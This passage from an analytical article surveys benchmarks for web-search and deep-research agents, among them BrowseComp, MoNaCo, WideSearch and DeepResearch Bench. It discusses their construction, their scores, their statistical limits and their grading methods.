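| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | – |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – |

The laboratories used different harnesses and amounts of computation, and OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how some answers have leaked onto the public web, and the scores for Opus 4.6 include a small correction for this. Both companies released newer models in November (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September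 figures may no longer be the highest.

GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, and Mythos 5 missed about 85 in its multi-agent setup. With that many questions, chance alone can shift a score near 91% by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so the 0.7-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is too small to show which of them searches better. BrowseComp can still distinguish weak agents from strong ones, but the best agents now miss so few questions that it can do little to distinguish them from one another.

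Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. *FineVerify* (2026) corrected confirmed annotation errors in a sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the version of the benchmark with a fixed collection. Screening for difficulty also tends to keep faulty questions, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks hard when a model that reasons correctly fails to match it.

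But wrong reference answers can't be very common. If Mythos 5 matched 93.3% of the references, at most about 7% are wrong, unless the model copied wrong answers from a leak or had memorized them. The human solvers disagreed with about 14% of the references (50 of 367), so many of those disagreements were probably the solvers' mistakes, or cases where two answers fit.

Wei and colleagues report that Deep Research failed 14% of the questions on all 64 attempts. When they gave it the reference answers to these questions and asked for supporting evidence on the web, it usually found some. This suggests that most of these questions were very hard, not faulty. However, a model told what to support may accept weak evidence, and finding support for one answer does not rule out another. How the last 7 to 9% divides between hard and faulty questions remains unknown. An auditor could check the questions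 that several leading models all miss, starting with those where the models give the same "wrong" answer.

### GAIA: easy for people, awkward for machines

GAIA dates from 2023 and has 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. Unlike BrowseComp's questions, these are difficult because a single question may require the agent to read a spreadsheet, look at an image, find a figure on a website and do a calculation. Most people can manage each of these steps. In the original test by Mialon and colleagues, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%, whereas BrowseComp's human solvers failed most of the time.

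*FineVerify* split questions into the separate requirements that an answer must meet, and found an average of 3.8 per question in a search-focused part of GAIA and 12.9 in BrowseComp-Plus. GAIA is therefore the better test of whether an agent can handle varied files and tools, but a weaker test of long searches.

### BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch: searching in Chinese

A translated BrowseComp would be a poor test of searching in Chinese. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) argue in *BrowseComp-ZH* that translated questions often become simple keyword matches. Sites that English-language searchers rely on, such as IMDb, also lack close Chinese equivalents. Information on the Chinese web is spread over separate platforms, names vary between them, and search engines often index specialised pages badly.

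They therefore had ten experts write 480 questions in Chinese, again working backwards from the answer. The experts tried three sets of keywords in each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised a question if its answer appeared on any first page of results. Other annotators then tried the questions using only search engines and solved 76 within ten minutes. Removing those left 404 questions.

Zhou and colleagues next checked whether any of the 404 questions had a second valid answer. Several of the best AI systems attempted the questions, and annotators examined any answer that differed from the reference. For 115 questions (28%), a different answer also met every condition, so Zhou and colleagues dropped them, leaving 289. Experts had written each question to have a single answer, so this high rate shows how often writers misjudge uniqueness. The check also favoured the systems that took part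 in it, because a question was removed if one of them found a valid alternative, while a valid alternative from any other system would count as an error.

In April 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research came first with 42.9%. Doubao's deep search and Perplexity, which both search in several rounds, scored 26.0% and 22.6%, while three products that searched only once scored between 7.6% and 12.2%. Because these products run on different models, the gap does not isolate the effect of repeated searching. A comparison within one model family is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% without web access, but DeepSeek's product scored 7.6% with search turned on. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode the model's existing knowledge.

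Several models could answer a good share of the Chinese questions from memory. o1 scored 29.1% on them without browsing, about three times its score on BrowseComp, so a correct answer was weaker evidence of searching than it was on BrowseComp.

xbench-DeepSearch, which the Chinese investment firm HongShan launched in 2025, is a set of 100 Chinese questions. Its contribution is a plan to replace the questions periodically, which limits the damage when answers leak. The questions are simpler than BrowseComp's, with an average of 4.0 requirements each in *FineVerify*'s count. The small number of them makes scores imprecise. GPT-5-mini, using one method for choosing among its own attempts, scored 49%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 59%.

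Both Chinese benchmarks are still useful for evaluating smaller models. *LexiHorizon* (October 2026) used them to compare a 9-billion-parameter agent with a larger model and a specialised search agent.

### LoHoSearch: letting a graph choose the clues

Zhao and colleagues argue that human writers limit how hard a benchmark can get, because they tend to pick people and things they have heard of and can't see how many others fit the same clue. LoHoSearch, published in June 2026, replaces the writer's judgement with a graph of Wikipedia, in which the nodes are 7.62 million articles and the edges are the 265 million links between them.

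For a link from article *A* to article *B*, Zhao and colleagues define the search space as every article of the same type as *A* that also links to *B*:

$$S(A\rightarrow B)=\{e \mid \text{type}(e)=\text{type}(A),\ (e\rightarrow B)\in\mathcal{G}\}$$

If *A* is a novel and *B* is an island, *S* contains every novel whose article links to the island's article. For about half of the questions, the software picks an obscure article as the answer and selects three of its links, with search spaces *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. Each must contain more than three articles. Any two of them must have at least two articles in common, so that no clue is superfluous, and all three together must leave only the answer:

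$$|S_i\cap S_j|>1,\qquad S_1\cap S_2\cap S_3=\{\text{answer}\}$$

The software then hides each linked article behind its own clues. In the remaining questions, up to ten articles link to one another in a web that may contain loops, so an agent can't solve one part at a time. A language model turns the links into deliberately vague descriptions, other agents look for alternative answers, and people review the result. The final set has 544 questions.

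Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both benchmarks to compare them.

| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy with the best memory handling and a final check | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| Average tool calls when right | 35 | 61 |
| Median tool calls when right | 26 | 59 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 34.74%, and no other model reached 16%. Zhao and colleagues used each model's default settings, under which GPT-5.5 and the Claude models ran without a reasoning mode, so their scores may understate what they can do. The test also predates the models that now lead BrowseComp. It is particularly unfavourable to DeepSeek's models, because Zhao and colleagues discarded questions that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly answered correctly.

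The graph guarantees only that no other article has the same links, so a vague description in English may still fit a second answer. Reviewers confirmed a unique answer for 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, they found no alternative but couldn't rule one out. Even if every question GPT-5.5 answered correctly was a confirmed one, the confirmed questions it missed make up at least 36% of the whole benchmark, so ambiguity can't account for most of the difficulty.

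### The argument from easy verification

All of these benchmarks rely on the idea that an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured this difference on BrowseComp, where GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one.

Grading takes even less work, because the grader already has the reference answer. The grading prompt that Zhou and colleagues adapted from BrowseComp tells the LLM judge to compare the system's answer with the reference without trying to solve the problem. This leaves little room for subjective judgement, so a laboratory can grade thousands of runs at low cost and another laboratory should get nearly the same marks. Some cases still require judgement, such as whether to accept a partial name. Zhao and colleagues found that a single combination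 of judge and prompt could be too strict or too lenient, so they averaged the scores from two combinations.

When answers are easy to check, an agent also benefits from continuing to search, because it can recognise and discard wrong candidates. *FineVerify* had GPT-5-mini attempt each question four times and then check the candidates against each of the question's requirements. On 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, accuracy rose from 53.3% for a single attempt to 64.0%.

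However, the argument has a gap, because checking a candidate shows that it fits the clues but not that it is the only one that does. In the invented example, a reader could confirm all five facts about one novel without ever hearing of a second novel that also fits. To show that the answer is unique, someone would have to search all the candidates, which the question makes difficult. The 115 questions that Zhou and colleagues dropped had all passed the easy check of the answer against the clues.

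The questions are also unlike what most people ask. Someone may want the title of a half-remembered novel, but few would know that the book's translator played chess without knowing its title. LoHoSearch's questions are even less like ordinary ones. One identifies a music producer only as someone who studied a subject historically defined by three methods, including individual casework.

Because only the final answer counts, an agent could find the translator, notice that only one of the translated novels was by a pharmacist, and answer without reading about the island. It would not have to weigh sources that disagree, decide what matters to a reader, or show that it had covered a subject completely. A comparison of four car makers requires all three, so an agent could score 90% on BrowseComp and still write a poor comparison.

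Wei and colleagues acknowledge that BrowseComp avoids some difficulties of real users' requests, such as writing long answers and resolving ambiguity. They write that it measures persistence and creativity in finding information, and they compare it to programming competitions, which are an incomplete but useful test of a coding agent.

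## Questions that need evidence from dozens of pages

Some questions are hard because they require many facts, even though each fact is easy to find. To work out which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients, someone has to look up where every laureate was born, and the evidence is spread over 871 Wikipedia pages. The question comes from MoNaCo (More Natural and Complex questions), a benchmark of 1,315 questions that Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues introduced in *MONACO* (2025). Its questions need evidence from an average of 43.3 pages, but the median is only 12 because a few questions that need far more pages raise the average.

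The answers are also much harder to check than BrowseComp's, because checking an answer to the Nobel question means repeating most of the research.

### How people wrote and answered MoNaCo

Wolfson and colleagues paid 24 crowdworkers to write MoNaCo's questions, each meant to interest one of 28 imagined people, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. They showed the writers time-consuming sample questions so that they would aim for the same difficulty. The writers did not start from an answer, so the questions read less like puzzles than BrowseComp's do. In a blind comparison of nine benchmarks, 18 graduate students judged that 20% of the sampled MoNaCo questions were probably written by a machine, compared with 7% for Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches.

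One MoNaCo question asks whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. The full plan for answering it has 16 steps and draws on 719 pages. In outline, the work goes like this:

1. List the European countries.
2. List the current political parties in each country.
3. Find each party's political position and its leader.
4. Find out whether each leader is a woman.
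5. Separate the left-wing parties from the right-wing ones and calculate the share of each group that a woman leads.
6. Compare the two shares.

No single crowdworker could reasonably do all of this, so Wolfson and colleagues divided the work. Four experienced workers broke the questions down into intermediate steps. Ten workers answered the intermediate questions from English Wikipedia and recorded the page and the sentence or table column that supported each answer. Software used each answer to generate the next questions. Once a worker had listed Sweden's parties, for example, the software could generate a question about who leads each one. Programs carried out the remaining steps, using 31 kinds of operation such as filtering, grouping and counting.

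The workers answered about 90,000 intermediate questions. The plan for a MoNaCo question has only about five steps on average, but a step such as "find each party's leader" produces one intermediate question per party. MoNaCo questions therefore average 66.5 intermediate questions each, with a median of 23.

The method makes the reference answers traceable but not perfect. When an intermediate question required a list, two workers' lists had to overlap by more than 77%, and the reference kept only the items both had listed. A correct item that only one worker found is therefore missing from the reference, and a model that finds it may lose precision. For questions with a single answer, Wolfson and colleagues compared the worker's answer with GPT-4o's and sent disagreements to another worker. This check would have missed any error that the first worker and GPT-4o shared.

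Some reference answers also go out of date. Wolfson and colleagues expect 34.1% of the answers to change every few years and 16.1% every year. European parties often replace their leaders, so an agent that searches today's web could answer the question about them correctly and still disagree with the reference. Each answer includes the date workers recorded it, so a tester can specify the period in the question.

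### Scores from memory, from one search and with all the evidence

Wolfson and colleagues tested 15 models, using GPT-4.1 as a judge to match each model's answers to the reference. Most of the tests were closed-book, so the model had no search tool. They also tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B under two other conditions. In one, the model received the top 20 results of a single BM25 search. In the other, called oracle evidence, it received all the evidence documents.

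| Model | Material supplied | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | None | 68.1% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | None | 66.4% | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | None | 57.4% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20 results from BM25 | 48.2% | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | All the evidence | 67.3% | 56.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | None | 55.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 20 results from BM25 | 44.2% | 33.3% | 35.1% |
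| Llama 3.1-405B | All the evidence | 66.7% | 56.6% | 58.8% |

o3 achieved the best score in the study, 61.2%, working entirely from memory, and it answered 38.7% of the questions perfectly. Language models can recall much of Wikipedia, the source of MoNaCo's evidence, so anyone who tests a search agent on MoNaCo should also report the model's closed-book score.

Single-pass BM25 retrieval lowered F1 by 11.7 points for GPT-4o and 12.6 for Llama compared with answering without documents. Twenty results can't cover a question that needs evidence from hundreds of pages, but missing evidence alone wouldn't have lowered the scores. The retrieved text must have led the models away from answers they could have produced from memory, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant documents.

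Supplying all the evidence raised F1 by about ten points, to roughly 59%, so the remaining errors can't be failures to find documents. The models still had to extract and combine facts from a very long prompt, and some of the shortfall may come from errors in the reference answers. The way a model works through the question also matters. When Wolfson and colleagues showed GPT-4o 21 worked examples that wrote out every intermediate answer, its F1 without any documents rose from 49.0% to 55.1%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old, and the study did not give the evidence to a reasoning model such as o3, which might have used it better.

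Wolfson and colleagues gave GPT-4o, again without search, the 8,549 intermediate questions whose answers are lists. When the correct list had two to five items, the model's recall was 61.1%. Recall fell to 53.5% for lists of 21 to 100 items, 27.6% for lists of 101 to 500, and 2.5% for the 18 lists with more than 500. Precision stayed near 80% on all the lists with more than 20 items, so most of the items GPT-4o gave for long lists were correct, but it left out many others.

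### Search agents on MoNaCo

Wolfson and colleagues did not run a search agent or any other system that retrieves repeatedly, so their results do not show how well deep research systems handle these questions. Two studies from October 2026 run agents on the full set.

*Pix2Evidence* (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent up to 15 searches per question, with three results per search. The agent scored between 46.7% and 48.2% F1, depending on the search index. GPT-5 had scored much higher from memory, at 60.1%, but the two studies used different prompts and judges, so the gap does not prove that searching lowered the score. The search limit is a more obvious problem, because 15 searches return at most 45 results. That is about the average number of pages that a question needs, and a small fraction of the 719 needed for the question about party leaders. Running all 1,315 questions cost about $57, or four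 cents per question, so the study tested fairly brief research.

*PANINI-DR* compared eight harnesses on MoNaCo and two other benchmarks, using the same language model and fixed document collections. Its own harness had the best average across the three benchmarks. An LLM judge assessed each MoNaCo answer three times, and the answer's score was the highest of the three F1 values, because a judge sometimes fails to match a correct item. Taking the highest value corrects that error but also keeps any assessment that was too generous, so scores will tend to be higher than those from a single assessment.

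### How errors compound

The chance of getting every step right, which was about 66% for four hops at 90% accuracy, falls quickly as questions require more steps. If errors are independent, an agent with 98% accuracy per step would get all 66 steps of an average-length MoNaCo question right only about 26% of the time (0.98⁶⁶). This model is the usual explanation for why agents that rarely make mistakes still fail at long tasks. But the average makes MoNaCo look harder than it is, because half of its questions need no more than 23 intermediate questions. The chance of getting 23 steps right is 63%, so the model predicts that the agent would get at least 31% of the benchmark entirely right even if it failed every longer question.

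Real errors also differ from the model in several ways, and not all of these differences help the agent. Many facts come from the same source, since about two thirds of MoNaCo's evidence is in tables and a single table can answer many intermediate questions. If 66 facts come from ten tables and the agent reads each whole table correctly 98% of the time, it gets all 66 facts right 82% of the time.

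Uneven difficulty instead lowers the chance of completing every step. If 64 of the 66 steps always succeed and the other two each succeed 34% of the time, the average accuracy is still 98%, but the chance of completing all the steps is only 12%.

One error can also lead to another, as when an agent names the wrong manufacturer for Lost Gravity and then reports the wrong country. An early omission can be just as damaging when a question covers many items. If the agent leaves Poland off its list of European countries, its answer will omit every Polish party, even if every later step is correct.

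Many errors do not change the final answer. Suppose women lead 40 of 120 left-wing parties and 25 of 130 right-wing ones, or 33% against 19%. An agent could miss ten parties of each kind and still correctly answer that left-wing parties are more likely to have a woman as leader. It could also guess and have an even chance of being right. If the question asked for a complete list of parties led by women, an agent that missed any of them would give an incomplete answer, and one that guessed would almost certainly be wrong.

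Finally, a system can find and fix its own mistakes. In *PANINI-DR*, a separate verification agent checks each finding against the cited evidence before other agents build on it. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that these checks improved its performance. If such checks cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5% per step, the chance of completing 66 independent steps would rise from 26% to 72%.

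### Complete lists and two ways to score them

Google's *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can produce a complete list. It contains 900 prompts in 17 fields. In one, the agent must find every country that, according to World Bank data for 2023, had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. Each prompt refers to a fixed date or an unchanging source, so its answer should stay the same. Some prompts have a single answer, but the benchmark is mainly of interest for those that require a set of answers.

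Suppose the correct list has 20 items, and an agent returns 16, of which 14 are correct. Its precision is 14/16, or 0.875, its recall is 14/20, or 0.70, and its F1 is about 0.78.

Exact-set scoring gives a zero to the same answer because it requires every correct item and nothing else. It would also give a zero to an agent that returned 19 of the 20 items with no errors, even though that agent's F1 would be 0.97. Which score is more useful depends on the task. Someone looking for possible suppliers can still use a list with 19 of the 20 names, but someone notifying every hospital that bought a faulty device needs all of them.

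Gupta and colleagues report both measures. They also count answers that contain the whole reference list plus extra items, and answers that contain nothing correct. These are some of their results from January 2026:

| System | Exact set | All correct items plus extras | Nothing correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
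| GPT-5, high effort | 59.4% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 40.2% |

The ranking can depend on the measure. GPT-5 produced more exactly correct lists than Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro had a higher F1 because fewer of its answers were entirely wrong. The difference in exactly correct lists could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about three points.

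Gemini Deep Research found the whole answer but added something wrong on about 10% of the prompts, found nothing correct on another 10%, and found only part of the answer on about 14%. In one failure that Gupta and colleagues describe, GPT-5 Pro located a spreadsheet with the airline punctuality figures it needed, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. In another, GPT-5 Pro was asked which botanists in a library's collection had never held a particular professorship. It found the full list of botanists but did not remove those who had held the post. In a third, Gemini Deep Research identified the right countries for a question about freight, but estimated the tonnages it could not find and ranked the countries wrongly.

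Later scores are higher. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, tested four models with different search providers and search budgets in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 77.0% under a rule that requires the complete list and no extras. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page lists an F1 of 95.0% for Kimi K3, a figure that the model's developer, Moonshot, reported in July without naming the harness. The two figures do not show which model is better at compiling lists. If Kimi K3 often missed one item in 20, it could have an F1 of 95% and still score much lower than Claude Opus 5 under the complete-list rule.

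### Filling a table with a thousand cells

ByteDance's *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) requires more facts per question than DeepSearchQA. Its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, come from real users' queries. In each task, the agent has to find all the members of a group and fill in a table about them. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with its date, name, country, city and venue. The reference table for that task has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. Reference tables average about 940 cells for the English tasks and 2,000 for the Chinese ones.

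In a study of 100 of the tasks, people spent an average of 2.3 hours and consulted 44 pages on each. Although none of the individual facts was especially hard to find, Wong and colleagues found that agents almost never produced a perfect table. Each agent's score below is an average over four attempts.

| 2025 results | Perfect tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
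| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent | 2.3% | 31.7% | 57.9% | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% | 27.6 | 11.6 |
| o3, one agent | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| o3, several agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% | 26.7 | 16.3 |
| One person | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% | – | – |

The human figures come from ten people who each did two tasks, with unlimited time and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. Four of their 20 tables were perfect. With so few tasks, the true rate of perfect tables could be from about 6% to 44%.

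The independence model fits these results poorly. If each cell had an independent 82% chance of being right, even a table of 100 cells would be perfect only a few times in a billion. People produced four perfect tables out of 20, so their errors must have been concentrated in some tables and absent from others.

Retrying helps an agent find more of the facts but rarely produces a table without errors. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each task and kept its best attempt. Cell F1 rose to nearly 80%, yet fewer than 20% of the tables were ever perfect. Because only a perfect table counts as a success, an agent that gets 4,999 of 5,000 cells right receives the same mark as one that returns nothing.

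A perfect score also depends on the reference table having no errors. If each reference cell had a 99.9% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, only 37% of tables with 1,000 cells would be free of mistakes, and an agent that got everything right would fail the rest. Wong and colleagues had several annotators check the tables repeatedly, but mistakes can still remain among thousands of cells, so row and cell F1 are safer guides to an agent's ability than the count of perfect tables.

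The scores are for search-equipped models and general assistants. Wong and colleagues had planned to include dedicated deep research products but left them out because they often wrote long reports with several tables when the task called for a single table. *DeepWideSearch* (2025), which combines this kind of broad collection with multi-step reasoning, found an average success rate of 2.39%. All of these results predate the models that now lead on BrowseComp.

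### Matching names and removing duplicates

To compute precision or recall, a grader must first match the agent's items to those in the reference. WideSearch uses one or more columns as a key to identify each row. For the concerts, the key is the date. An LLM first matches different spellings of the same key, and software then lines up the rows and compares the other cells. Dates and numbers are compared by rules, and things like venue names by an LLM judge. On a sample of 200 answers, the results agreed with human grading about 98% of the time.

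A mistake in a row's key counts as two errors. If an agent dates the Brisbane concert of 4 February 2010 to 5 February, the grader finds no matching row, so it counts one row as missing and another as wrong, even though the city and venue are right.

Looser matching can treat different items as the same. When Wolfson and colleagues compared two workers' lists for MoNaCo, they counted two names as a match if one contained all the words of the other. This rule correctly matches "Barack Obama" with "Barack Hussein Obama", but it would also match "Republic of the Congo" with "Democratic Republic of the Congo", a different country. They graded the models' final answers with an LLM judge, which can use knowledge about the items but may apply it inconsistently.

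Agents face the same problem while they are searching. One page may use a company's legal name and another its brand, and an agent that does not recognise them as the same company will list it twice. Take the earlier example of an agent that returned 16 items when the correct list had 20, and suppose now that the two wrong items were duplicates of correct ones under other names. The score depends on how the grader treats them:

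| Treatment of the two duplicates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge them with the originals | 14/14 = 1.00 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Count them as wrong items | 14/16 = 0.875 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Count them as further correct items | 16/16 = 1.00 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.89 |

The last method is a mistake because it rewards the agent for repeating answers, but a judge that checks items one at a time can easily make it. DeepSearchQA's formulas count only distinct answers, which rules out the mistake in principle, though the judge still has to detect when two names refer to the same thing.

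### Knowing when to stop

An agent looking for one hidden fact can stop when it finds a candidate that fits every clue, but an agent compiling a list gets no such signal. A search that returns nothing new doesn't show whether the list is complete, and Gupta and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist".

Most of the agents in WideSearch stopped early. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4 opened an average of 3.4 pages per task, while people consulted 44. Recall was lower than precision throughout, and Wong and colleagues found that agents often gave up after a failed search without trying different words. But more searching was not enough by itself. Running ByteDance's own Doubao-Seed-1.6 in reasoning mode as a team of agents raised its searches per task from 22 to 52, but its share of perfect tables stayed at about 2.5%.

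An agent can also raise its recall by including more doubtful items. *TaxoBench* (2026) asked agents to find the papers that experts had cited on a topic. The best of seven agents, o3, found 20.9% of them, with an F1 of 24.4%. In a second test, three newer agents reached a recall of up to 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, but none had an F1 above 19.7%. The topics were worded differently in the second test, so the comparison is not exact. The scores also understate precision, because a relevant paper that the experts did not cite counts as an error.

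Researchers who study document search call the task of finding every relevant document "total recall". Lawyers do this when they must hand over every relevant email, and scientists do it when they review all the trials of a drug. *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* (2018) listed as future work a better way to estimate the share of relevant documents found so far. With a reliable estimate, a searcher could decide whether to continue.

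One simple estimate comes from ecologists, who use it to count animals. Two searchers work separately. If the first finds *n*₁ correct items, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* items appear in both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two agents find 14 and 15 items, with 12 in common. Together they have 17 different items, and the formula estimates a total of 17.5, which suggests that the list is almost complete. But if the true total is 20, as in the earlier example, the estimate is too low. The formula is reliable only if finding an item in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two agents that use the same search engine will both tend to find the famous items and miss the obscure ones, so their lists will overlap more than those of independent searches, which lowers the estimate. A count from an independent source, such as a regulator's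 statement that it has licensed 20 companies, is a better check when one exists.

Total Recall QA uses questions with a single answer that depends on every relevant document. For example, if an agent has to report the average revenue of 30 companies and misses two of them, its answer will almost certainly be wrong, however accurately it read the other 28 reports. The grader has only one value to compare, which avoids the difficulties of matching lists. But a wrong value does not show whether the agent missed two companies or 20, so a tester also needs to measure evidence recall.

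### When the answer has to be calculated

DeepWeb-Bench specifies the rows and columns of each task's table in advance, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop. The hard part is producing the 64 values. In every task, only one of the eight columns requires a figure that a company or regulator has published. Four require the agent to calculate a value from published figures, and two require it to work out what would happen in a given scenario or if a trend continued. The last tests how the agent responds when sources conflict or no reliable figure exists. The reference answer for a cell cites 3.2 web addresses on average.

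A cell about BYD, the Chinese car maker, asks for the company's gross profit per vehicle. The reference answer, about 28,500 yuan, is the car business's revenue (602 billion yuan) multiplied by its gross margin (20.2%) and divided by 4.27 million vehicles. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 found all three numbers but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan. That calculation gives about 36,800 yuan, which is 29% too high. Xie and colleagues describe the answer as 34% too low, which does not follow from the figures they give. GPT-5.5 received half marks, and Claude Opus 4.7, which used the right revenue, received full marks.

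To see how common such errors were, two annotators classified 500 failed cells:

| Cause of failure | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Made an error in the calculation | 31% | 24% |
| Gave a precise figure that the evidence did not support | 22% | 38% |
| Chose between conflicting sources without saying so | 18% | 14% |
| Answered about the wrong scope | 15% | 12% |
| Did not find an available source | 14% | 12% |

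Xie and colleagues' scores by type of column support a weaker claim than their conclusion that retrieval is not the bottleneck. Across the nine models, cells that asked for a directly published figure averaged 32.8%, compared with 26.1% for cells that required a calculation. If finding and reading the sources were easy, the first average should be much higher. The time limit may partly explain the low scores, since it leaves only 28 seconds per cell, but the classification has no category for running out of time.

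The subject matters at least as much as the type of column. The models averaged 83% on the task about luxury goods companies, which publish plentiful figures in similar formats, and 15% on the one about US mortgage investment trusts, whose accounts are harder to compare. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in May 2026, 33.4%, but its results on individual tasks ranged from 17% to 92%, so the overall score is a poor predictor of how it would do on any particular industry.

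## Grading long research reports

A grader can check BYD's gross profit per vehicle against a single figure, but there is no such figure for grading a report to an investor on whether BYD can sustain that profit. One good report might focus on battery costs and another on competition abroad, and both could be accurate throughout. The grader has to decide whether each report covers what the investor needs and whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, and two experts may well disagree.

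Researchers grade long research reports by comparing them with another report, checking them against a list of criteria, or counting their errors. An LLM judge usually does the grading, because people can't read thousands of reports every time a new system comes out.

### Comparison with a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, written by experts in 22 fields. To choose the mix of fields, Du, Xu and colleagues had a language model sort 96,147 real queries to a chatbot with web search. The model classed 44,019 of them as deep research, and the 100 tasks follow the same mix of fields as those queries. FutureSearch's similarly named Deep Research Bench (Bosse and colleagues, 2025) is a different test, whose tasks have worked-out answers.

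The judge writes the criteria, and the grading works like this:

1. The judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the weights.
2. For each of these qualities, the judge writes criteria specific to the task and gives each one a weight.
3. It reads the system's report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
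4. The software combines the scores.

In the formula, *W* is the weight of a quality *d*, *w* is the weight of a criterion *k* within it, and *s* is the score of report *R* on that criterion:

$$S(R)=\sum_d W_d\sum_k w_{d,k}\,s_{d,k}(R),\qquad \text{final score}=\frac{S(\text{report})}{S(\text{report})+S(\text{reference})}$$

Suppose the four qualities have weights of 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15, and a report scores 7, 7, 8 and 7 out of ten on them. Its total is 7.2. If the reference report's total is 8.0, the final score is 7.2/(7.2 + 8.0), or 0.474. A score of 0.5 means the judge rated the two reports equally.

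The division narrows the gaps between scores. Against the same reference, a report with perfect marks would get only 0.556, and one with half the reference's marks would get 0.333. In the first results, which Du and colleagues multiplied by 100, Gemini Deep Research scored 48.9, OpenAI's system 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and Grok's 40.2. These scores correspond to roughly 96%, 89%, 73% and 67% of the reference reports' marks.

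The reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini Deep Research, which ranked first, was therefore compared with its own earlier reports and graded by its own underlying model. Its score of just under 50 is about what one would expect from a system compared with itself.

Du and colleagues give the judge a reference report because judges that see one report at a time tend to score everything highly. Removing the reference lowered the judge's agreement with experts about which of two reports was better from 71.3% to 66.6%. Agreement was 58.9% when the judge was simply asked for a score, with none of this procedure. Removing all the weights lowered agreement by only 0.2 percentage points.

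Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, object that the tasks often don't specify the intended audience, format or scope, so two systems may reasonably answer different questions. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) introduces a version with refined prompts and added checklists. The paper also points out that a final report is poor evidence of how well a system searched. Du and colleagues do score citations, but separately from report quality.

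### Rubrics written by experts

If experts write the criteria in advance, the judge doesn't have to decide what a good report contains. *DRACO* (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity, describes a benchmark of 100 tasks that began as requests to the company's deep research product. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the rubrics. For each rubric, one expert wrote a draft with help from a language model, and a second expert reviewed it.

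A task has 39 criteria on average. About half concern specific facts, and the rest cover analysis, presentation and citations. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for the roughly one in ten that describe faults. The judge decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the positive weights add up to 200 and a report earns 150 of them but also has a fault worth −25, it scores 62.5%. Dangerous medical advice can have a weight of −500, which would reduce the score to zero, the minimum.

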